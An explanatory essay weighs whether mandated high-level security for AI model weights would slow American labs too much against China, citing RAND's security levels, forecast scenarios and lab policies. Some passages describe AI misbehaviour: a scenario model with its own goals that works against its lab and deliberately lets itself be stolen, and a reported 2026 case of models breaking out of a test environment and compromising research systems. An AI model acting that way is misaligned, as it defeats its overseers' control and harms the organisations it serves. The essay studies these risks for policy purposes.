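# Does Strict Security for AI Model Weights Cost Too Much Research Speed to Be Mandated?

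## What the security levels are and what the highest ones demand

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. As models have grown more capable, researchers and officials have begun to worry that foreign intelligence services will steal these files. Some want governments to require labs to protect the files well enough to stop a state from stealing them. This protection costs money, but the debate is mostly about time, because isolated networks, vetted staff and restricted tools slow researchers down. The American companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also compete with Chinese companies, so slower research may put them at a disadvantage.

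Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts from labs, government and the security industry.

### Weights and secrets

Training a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its day, takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and many unpublished techniques. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who takes the weights can use the model without training it, and needs only computers to run it on and its architecture (how the weights fit together), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

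A lab that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. The lab cannot take the file back, either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral.

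The size of model weights helps defenders. A frontier model fills terabytes, so moving it out through a narrow connection takes a long time, and most people who use the model never need to read the file. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how behind a model, are far smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on this problem, found them scattered across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives illustrative sizes of about 2 terabytes for the weights and 1 kilobyte for a useful share of a month's secrets. Dean calls that a millionfold gap, but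 the two figures imply a ratio of about two billion to one.

Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained this method before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in making its own models useful, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to exploit it. Because the assets differ so much, the sequel gives secrets a parallel five-level scale, and a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights while staying at level 2 on its secrets.

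### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND defined each security level by the attacker that it should stop, and described each attacker by people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
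| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

SL3 includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, despite their limited resources, because they already have access. Strict security means SL4 or SL5. An SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. The leading cyber powers can mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve the SL5 type for a handful of targets. SL4 therefore suits a lab that is one target among many, while SL5 suits one that is a major state's top priority. RAND was also less confident about SL5. It wrote that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers,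 but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each one against an average technology company. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the attack that the defence counters. For example, the experts gave a crime syndicate at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding by placing a spy among the job applicants, a standard state operation 40 to 60 percent, and a top-priority state operation over 80 percent. These figures are rounded expert judgements, and RAND thought they might well understate the threat, since most advanced attacks never become public.

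### The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks

For each level RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that it estimated to be the minimum. The lists are cumulative. At SL3 a lab already caps the number of people who may work directly with the weights on an isolated network at 50, and the number who may copy them at 20. The main additions above that are these:

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Servers physically separate from everything else, with a few managed connections | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that run the model but cannot output its weights |
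| Data going out | Hardware caps total output at a small share of the file's size per year, for example 5 percent | At most 50 gigabytes a month, with approval from several people |
| Staff | For those with direct access, screening on the pattern of the US programme for nuclear weapons personnel | Nobody handles the system alone; bodyguards for executives and staff with sensitive access |
| Premises | Guards on every route in; no phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards, frequent searches for hidden devices, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |
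| Suppliers | Only approved applications; audited code on all hardware | Software and hardware made in-house or by exceptionally trusted sources |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

The cap on output works by slowing theft. If a model fills 1 terabyte and the cap is 5 percent of that a year, a thief who captured every outgoing byte would need 20 years to remove the whole file. But a compressed copy, or only part of the model, may be good enough. If a tenth of the data is enough, the theft would take two years, so RAND advised labs to set such limits as though the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. For a model of this size, SL5 allows more output than SL4. At SL5 the protection comes from the people who must review each transfer and from the rule that transfers should be rare.

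Several of the measures directly affect research. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning software would pass an SL4 review because it depends on so much outside code. A lab would have to secure that software at great effort or write its own. Changes to the code that touches the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review, and a security team of about 100 people can veto decisions about networks, products and working conditions. At SL5, RAND expected training to move inside the isolated network, along with any research that needs direct access to the weights. If a system there breaks down, staff have to fix it without connecting an outside device. For the top level of security for secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

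No lab could have met the full SL5 benchmark in 2024, when RAND called it "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. The sealed devices in the table did not exist in a form suited to AI. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, was immature on the processors that run AI models, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access. Work on these gaps has continued since. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for SL5 sites that would run finished models with limited connections and fixed software. IFP, a think tank, published a call for a national sprint towards SL5, written by the team behind the original report. A first draft of an industry standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026.

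The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how much security is needed beyond that. Some said the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, anything stricter than SL3 is unnecessary, and if the second is right, even strict security fails against the attacker who matters most. The case for strict security therefore depends on the truth lying somewhere in between.

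Experts disagreed most sharply about the measures that reduce productivity the most. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a narrower disagreement over secrets. Neither side much disputed that the top levels cost a great deal, but they differed over whether the benefits were worth it. RAND described its benchmarks as a rough guide, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a legislator who wrote "SL4" into a bill would still have to decide what counts as meeting it.

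### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publish their position on RAND's scale, so the available placements are outsiders' estimates. In April 2025 Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL2 for weights and thought that Google might be at SL3. Dean based the SL2 estimate on an assumption that around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily work, which leaves a lab exposed to insiders. A month later Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards SL5, gave a personal estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. The labs may have changed levels since then.

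In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was applying ASL-3, a standard from its own scale rather than RAND's. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows the labs' safety policies, the standard did not aim to protect against state programmes that specifically target the company, or against some insiders, so it never aimed at SL4. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving those protections. It also recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. It has started two research projects on more ambitious protections, listed in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which redacts details of its current defences.

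There is less evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, writing before Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, judged that OpenAI's "High" security standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but was too vague to check. Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for when humans have largely left the research loop. These are one reader's interpretations of plans, which don't show what the labs have built. Still, none of these estimates or policies puts a lab fully at SL4 today.

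### What counts as a mandate

A security mandate is a binding government requirement that a lab reach a stated level of security. A mandate from a legislature or regulator covers every lab that fits its description. A government can also write the requirement into a contract, but then it binds only labs that accept the contract, and only while the contract runs. A lab that thinks the requirement would slow its work too much can decline. Incentives are not mandates because they aren't binding. Thiergart, for instance, suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a given level.

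Voluntary cooperation is weaker still, because the lab can withdraw from it. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic then concluded that some of those commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, since it might otherwise fall behind, and made them conditional. A mandate would take that choice away from every lab under the government's jurisdiction, but it would not bind labs in China.

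Opponents of a mandate argue that strict security would slow American labs so much that China would catch up or pull ahead. Supporters reply that China can erase an unprotected lead by stealing the weights, so it is worth losing some speed to protect the rest of the lead.

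## How forecast scenarios trade speed against security

No public estimate puts a lab fully at SL4, so nobody has yet seen strict security slow a real race. Some researchers have instead written detailed scenarios of how that might happen. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to the end of 2027. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and present the story as their best guess. Its figures are either forecasts or numbers chosen to make the plot concrete.

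### The theft in AI 2027

In the scenario, a model called Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026 than it could without AI. This makes the weights worth stealing, because China could use them to speed up its own research by nearly as much. OpenBrain's security is at SL2, which is typical of a fast-growing company of about 3,000 people. Around 5 percent of its staff work on security, and they are highly capable, but the company mostly stops them from adopting policies that could slow research.

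Dean explains why a lab might favour speed at first and tighten security later. In 2025 anyone can download Chinese models that are close to the American ones, so American labs gain more from giving many employees access to the weights than from guarding them. In 2026 the American lead begins to compound, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. OpenBrain then moves to SL3 without a government order, mainly by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres.

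By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence thinks it can get past SL3 with help from its spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. It could take Agent-1 now, but it decides to wait for a better model, at the risk of facing better defences. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. Only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what the model can do, and several people in the project are spies.

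In February, some officials suggest nationalising OpenBrain. The President's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, argue that this would ruin a productive company, and the President settles for adding security requirements to its defence contract. This security mandate binds only one lab and comes too late to prevent China from stealing Agent-2 the same month.

In the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to take control of about 25 servers that hold copies of the model. They extract the encryption keys that protect the weights in memory, wait for a routine update and copy about 4 percent of the file from each server. Each piece is around 100 gigabytes and leaves within a couple of minutes, slowly enough to avoid a major spike in the data centre's traffic. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. A hardware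 cap on output, like the one in RAND's SL4 benchmark, would have blocked this route.

### What each fix costs in the story

After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the simplest robust fix would be to close every fast connection out of the data centres. OpenBrain decides against it because moving large files would become impractically slow. Its data centres are spread across the country, and those that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly. OpenBrain closes most of its external connections but keeps the fast links between training sites, with closer monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that throttling those links would slow progress too much, but they do not estimate the size of the slowdown.

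By May the newest model, Agent-3, fills about 10 terabytes. OpenBrain has closed many of its fast internet connections, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. In the forecast, these closures have a "relatively low penalty to progress" and bring the lab to SL4 for its weights.

This version of SL4 is looser than RAND's. Dean counts a lab as reaching a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching attacker from taking the weights within two months. For a 10-terabyte file, that means keeping the thief below 5 terabytes a month, which a lab can do largely by limiting the bandwidth of its connections. RAND's benchmark also includes audited code, approved applications and staff screening, all of which affect daily work much more. The low penalty is therefore a forecast for one measure that disrupts research fairly little, and the full SL4 list would presumably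 slow research more. Even in the story, the measure offers no guarantee against a top-priority operation, and American intelligence agencies are confident only that they would have advance warning of one.

The defence contract also requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time. Some non-Americans lose their jobs or their access, as do people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, whom the government sees as potential whistleblowers. AI 2027 calls the loss of staff only "somewhat costly", because AI already does so much of the research. It estimates that by June, removing every human researcher would slow research by 50 percent, so losing a fraction of them should slow it much less. The same rule would cause a greater slowdown at a lab where people still did most of the research.

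The clearances also only partly work. One spy keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August, when the government wiretaps employees and catches the spy. The government also orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. AI 2027 doesn't estimate how much either step slows research.

DeepCent isolates itself more aggressively than OpenBrain. It gathers much of its computing power at one site beside a nuclear power plant, closes the external connections and divides its staff into separate groups. AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to a shortage of chips and does not say how much the isolation slows research. Isolation may slow DeepCent less than it would slow OpenBrain, since a lab concentrated at one site has less need for fast links across the country.

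Kokotajlo and colleagues never combine these effects into an overall slowdown. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress accelerates from 10 times the normal human pace in June to 25 times in August, so even a large slowdown would be hard to spot in the scenario. Dean's supplement gives slowdown percentages only for sabotage. It forecasts that by December 2027, American cyberattacks will slow DeepCent by 40 percent and Chinese attacks will slow OpenBrain by 5 percent. Dean thinks DeepCent would have fared far worse without its isolation. On this forecast, strict security also preserves some research speed, so a full estimate of how much it slows research would have to subtract that benefit.

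### How much of the lead survives

By August 2027 DeepCent has adapted the stolen model and is two months behind OpenBrain, compared with about six months a year earlier. It moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too little computing power. China has 10 percent of the world's supply, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent. DeepCent's AI makes the company's algorithmic research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's makes its research 25 times faster, and AI 2027 forecasts that the gap will widen.

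Calendar months are a poor measure of a lead because research speeds up so much. In mid-2026, when AI multiplies the pace of research by about 1.5, a six-month lead equals about nine months of algorithmic research at the human pace. At 10 to 25 times the human pace, a two-month lead equals 20 to 50 months. By that measure, OpenBrain is further ahead in August 2027 than it was before the theft.

It is also hard to say how much the theft itself contributed. AI 2027 has no version of the story in which the theft fails, so the two-month gap can't be compared with anything. Some of DeepCent's progress comes from algorithmic secrets, and its spies also supply the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

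The shorter lead matters again in September 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to suspend it. The leadership hesitates, partly because DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain would have more room to slow down if its security had been stronger in 2026.

### The forecasts and polls behind the story

Dean forecast that either country would need about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, even with a top-priority government effort. By the story's dates, OpenBrain would have had to start from SL3 in February 2026 to reach SL5 before the theft. But that February it was still at SL2, and Agent-1 had just begun to speed up OpenBrain's research.

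The 12-month figure is based partly on a poll of ten people at an online session in January 2025. Dean asked them to suppose that the US government had learned of a Chinese theft of a model able to solve every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. On average, they estimated a 33 percent chance that the government would then urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean took this low probability as a reason to allow 12 months. The group also estimated a 51 percent chance that a government project of 200 leading American researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the selection process tried to prevent it. For a Chinese project, the estimate was 32 percent.

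An earlier poll, at a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, drew 27 responses from 30 participants.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
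| If security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier project would take less than six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The second result gives some support to a mandate, but the statement combined legal requirements, incentives and government help, so someone who thought generous subsidies and technical assistance would be enough could also have agreed. People who attend a security workshop may also take the threat more seriously than the rest of the industry does. Dean reports no question about how much SL5 would slow research, the estimate opponents of a mandate most need.

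A scenario can't supply that number either, because its authors choose the size of every effect. It is more useful for showing how one decision depends on another. In a general argument about speed, it would be easy to overlook that a lab with scattered data centres can't simply disconnect them, or that automation makes losing staff less damaging. The AI Futures Project calls the story "one of many possible futures" and considers its forecasts through 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, and the theft and all the fixes come in 2027.

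*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same authors, put real AI progress at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's predicted pace, and their later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to about 70 to 90 percent. Accuracy about pace doesn't make the scenario's estimates of how much security slows research more reliable. The authors also have views about speed, and in 2026 they proposed slowing AI development, although they described the aim of *AI 2027* as predictive accuracy.

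### Scenarios with other assumptions

A second AI Futures Project story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), keeps the same timeline but gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each a month behind. After China steals Agent-2, the government adds security requirements to all three labs' contracts. The labs comply but still put capabilities first, because a lab that slows down would lose to its two domestic rivals. A requirement that slowed all three equally should relieve some of that pressure, though the story doesn't explore this.

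In October 2027 China steals a second model, Agent-4. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, has developed goals of its own, and deliberately lets the theft succeed without anyone at OpenBrain noticing. The American government then shuts Agent-4 down as untrustworthy, but DeepCent has already used the stolen copy to improve its own AI. By early November the United States is behind China for the first time, and it regains a narrow lead only in December. In another story by the same group, a theft only shortens the American lead, whereas here it helps to end it briefly. The effect of a theft depends on what the thief takes and whether the victim can keep using its own model.

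Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios, neither of which involves stolen weights. In the first, America and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead because they have tightened controls on chips and curbed distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In the second, they have done neither, and Chinese labs trail by only a few months. Strict security for weights would not stop those labs from obtaining chips or distilling stronger models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing rivals from distilling its models. But the paper raises the concern that in a close race, governments may avoid policies that encourage responsible development for fear of falling behind, and this concern applies to security too.

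*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND policy exercise about a similar race. Participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have already built it and asked for government support. Participants often called for more investment and looser energy rules, and they looked for ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Training on such data could make a lab's weights more valuable to a thief, yet the report's key takeaways do not mention protecting them. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already objected to putting speed ahead of security in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted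 if China could steal the result.

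## The case that mandated security would hand China an advantage

Aschenbrenner's opponents can agree that theft is a serious danger and still reject a security mandate. They argue that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so a small lead can grow into a large one, and Chinese labs are close enough to take that lead if American labs slow down. Strict security adds friction to almost every experiment, so a mandate from Washington would hold back all American labs while Chinese labs carried on at full speed.

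OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal framework, reports early signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Anthropic expects a period of great acceleration for similar reasons. It also thinks that Chinese labs have world-class researchers and have stayed close to American labs by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models, although a shortage of computing power holds them back. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a wider gap and a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen technology to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. Those figures are the blog's reading of Chinese intentions, not measurements.

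There is less evidence about the slowdown. AI Lab Watch wrote that SL5 "would be very costly, especially because it would slow development", but based this claim on impressions from conversations with security specialists.

A slowdown could erase an American lab's lead over a Chinese one. Suppose the Chinese lab is 6 months behind and both move at the same pace until strict security slows the American lab by 20 percent. After 30 months of strict security, the American lab has made 24 months' worth of progress. The Chinese lab has spent 6 months reaching the American lab's starting point and 24 months making the same progress, so the two are level. In general, the time until the lead runs out equals the lead divided by the slowdown. With a 6-month lead, that is 60 months for a 10 percent slowdown and 15 months for a 40 percent one. All these numbers are illustrative. The formula still works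 if research accelerates, as long as both labs would accelerate in the same way, but each month of lead then represents more progress.

The result depends heavily on assuming that both labs progress at the same pace. If the Chinese lab progresses half as fast, as DeepCent does by August 2027 in *AI 2027*, the American lab can lose up to half its speed without ever falling behind. The argument against a mandate is therefore strongest if Chinese labs can get enough chips to keep up.

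### When one lab acts alone

The argument is simplest when a single lab considers adopting strict security voluntarily. AI Lab Watch argues that a lab that moved to SL5 alone would become less competitive, except perhaps as a favoured partner of the US government, so labs don't plan to do it. It concludes that strong security requires coordination.

Google DeepMind (2025) also called security a collective-action problem, but stressed the benefit more than the cost, writing that one lab's protections have much less social value if the rest of the field does not adopt them. A thief who can't get into Google can steal a similar model from a competitor, so a lab that acts alone may lose speed and still fail to keep the capability from China.

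Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) weighs security against "costs to innovation". It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The lowest level it recommends, SL2+, is SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Capability | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2+ | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
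| Helping with major cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences could limit the harm, so the cost of more security is probably not justified |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | SL2+ | Harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself, which counts against costly measures |
| Substantially accelerating AI progress | SL3 | Much of the acceleration comes from the systems around the model, so the weights alone matter less |
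| Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | SL4 | A thief could quickly build far more powerful AI, so exceptional security is worth a substantial cost |

Google thus makes an argument about cost in documents that deal directly with security, but it doesn't quantify the cost, and it describes the problem as one between AI developers, not between countries. It says that the whole field must adopt SL4, and that otherwise its recommendations would be "of limited social utility". Google can also treat its own security as adequate if it matches what other labs apply to similar models. If every lab uses that test, each can justify its security by citing the others, and none has to be the first to strengthen it.

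Anthropic has raised its security alone. When it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But in May 2025, the same month it activated those safeguards, it had narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders and by insiders working for a state. Anthropic said that theft by a small number of employees would not significantly change the risks ASL-3 was meant to address, while AI Lab Watch suspected that the company could not meet the earlier version. Either way, the costs Anthropic called reasonable were those of a standard that did not aim to stop a determined state.

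Anthropic warned that higher security levels might cost much more and could be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace and the careful ones could lose their ability to do safety research. This passage is about safety measures in general, including security, and Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen.

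In the policy, Anthropic makes two promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors. They apply once Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research or help to double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them. Opponents of a mandate have in mind a close race against a competitor that cuts corners. Anthropic makes no firm promise for that case, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in circumstances beyond the two it lists.

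OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the same problem with an exception. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches its highest danger level, Critical, until it has worked out which safeguards and security controls such a model needs. In OpenAI (2026), a May post about new legal requirements, the company described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

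In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Around the same time, its models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by putting stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, cutting riskier work off from the internet, and removing shared services that an attacker might exploit. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

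OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other research jobs that had not yet moved to the new environment. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

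This is the most concrete account of lost time and computing power that a leading lab has published, but it describes measures to contain models rather than to prevent theft, which is the aim of strict security. Both involve isolated networks and tighter access. The 20 percent figure covers only the computing power used for monitoring, so it does not mean that research slowed by 20 percent. OpenAI also held back the largest run to gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended, which a security mandate would not necessarily require. The episode does show that a lab will sometimes accept a considerable delay even when no law makes its competitors do the same.

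### What changes if every American lab must comply

A mandate that covered every American lab would remove much of this problem. No lab would have to fear being overtaken by an American competitor that skimped on security, and a Chinese thief could no longer turn to a less protected American lab. The collective-action argument is a reason for labs not to act alone, and if anything it supports a mandate.

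The labs' own proposals point the same way. Anthropic thinks the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for outside bodies to oversee all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, asks governments to "enact safety and security requirements" that cover frontier developers, companies that run models, and people who use them. These would be binding security rules, but broader and less specific than a requirement to reach SL4.

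Opponents can answer that the same rules could burden some labs more than others. A lab with scattered data centres, for example, might lose ground to one with a single large site. Labs would also have trouble checking that their competitors were complying. AI Lab Watch points out that a lab can't simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so others will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Government inspectors could help, but more people would then have access to sensitive systems.

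A more serious objection is that the mandate would not bind Chinese labs. A national requirement solves the collective-action problem among American labs, but the same problem remains between countries.

### What officials say about regulation and China

Politicians often invoke the race with China when they oppose AI regulation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, collected several examples while criticizing the idea of a race. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style regulations. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

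The leader of a technology trade group called a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation important in the race against China. A lobbyist argued that differing state rules would slow the United States down, and supporters of the moratorium ran advertisements with a similar message.

None of these general statements about AI policy mentions protecting model weights. Cruz's objection could apply to a security mandate, since any binding rule might slow innovation. The lobbyist's complaint about a patchwork of state rules would not apply to a single federal requirement. Someone worried about Chinese theft could just as easily cite Schumer's warning about falling behind in favour of a mandate.

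Fear of China has also led officials to support restrictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration came to focus on slowing Chinese progress by limiting access to chips. It cites January 2025 Axios reporting that every background conversation with senior Biden officials came back to China. The chip restrictions mainly affected China, whereas a security mandate would apply to American labs, so support for one doesn't imply support for the other. But believing in the race doesn't automatically give an official a reason to oppose every rule.

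When Anthropic explained its policy change in February 2026, it blamed an "anti-regulatory" political climate, a shift in public policy towards competitiveness and economic growth, and the limited progress of safety discussions at the federal level. This suggests that a security mandate might meet resistance even from people who have never considered how much it would slow research.

### When one country acts alone

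The argument about the national lead does not depend on opposing regulation in general. If every American lab reaches SL4 and loses a fifth of its speed, competition among them is fair, but Chinese labs have lost no speed. If Chinese labs would otherwise match the American pace, they catch up after 30 months, as in the earlier calculation. The United States would also lose some of the time its labs might need to make their models safe.

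The most direct objection is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on American labs would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. Among other options, they propose a temporary pause, or a rule that labs may automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. These measures would slow progress on purpose, whereas a security mandate would slow it as a side effect, but the same mechanism would apply in both cases.

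If Chinese labs get much of their speed from American models, they will slow down when those models improve more slowly. This would not happen immediately, since a lab that is six months behind can still learn from existing American models. Copying also becomes less useful as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. To pull clearly ahead, Chinese labs would need their own research to progress faster than research at the slowed American labs.

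Opponents can reply that even a reduced lead is a loss, and that Chinese labs also do original work. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from American models, so it isn't clear how strong this objection is. Lifland and colleagues also developed their tentative proposals in less than a week. They aimed to reduce existential risk, and someone who cares more about American power might accept less of a slowdown.

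Astral Codex Ten raises a different objection, that China may not be competing in the way Washington imagines. It says Chinese leaders don't really believe that AI will rapidly improve itself, and are content to trail in models while they put AI into robots, drones and weapons. If so, a modest loss of speed in American labs might matter less than how quickly the United States puts its models to use. An opponent of a mandate can answer that Chinese priorities could change once AI visibly speeds up research, and that by then it would be too late to recover a lost lead.

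Supporters of strict security can also point out that the calculation above assumes the American lead would stay at six months without a mandate, when a successful theft would shorten it.

Another answer is to bring other countries under the same rules. Anthropic wants governments to harmonise any national regulation to avoid a race to the bottom, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for complementary national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. Anthropic adds that labs should base their level of security on the strongest plausible thief outside a credible safety regime, so members of the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. An agreement that included China could therefore make a mandate less unfair and reduce the level of security it had to require. Without such an agreement, American labs need the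 most protection when it slows them the most relative to China.

### Security so strict that work stops

The most pessimistic argument is about AI that makes AI research ten times faster. Some people think a lab with such a model would need SL5 for its weights, and soon afterwards similar protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of the model on its own computers. They want security strong enough that one of China's highest-priority cyber operations would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. The stakes depend on whether "ten times faster" refers to employees' work or to overall progress. AI Lab Watch estimates that making every employee ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour.

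Sceptics with experience of formal security work doubt that anyone could achieve SL5 for model weights, which are in constant use. They have seen organisations ask for a very high level of assurance, refuse the measures that would provide it, and then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They expect the same to happen with isolated networks and strict controls on suppliers. They also think effective security would more or less shut a lab down and leave the frontier to whichever lab refused to adopt it. On this view, a strictly enforced SL5 mandate would amount to a ban on frontier research in the United States, while a loosely enforced one would take time and money without stopping the theft.

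OpenAI's experience in 2026 is some evidence that isolation need not stop research. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one at a time. Research became slower and more awkward, but it continued. Sceptics can fairly respond that OpenAI did not have to vet its whole supply chain or withstand a billion-dollar intelligence operation, and many of its jobs were still paused in August.

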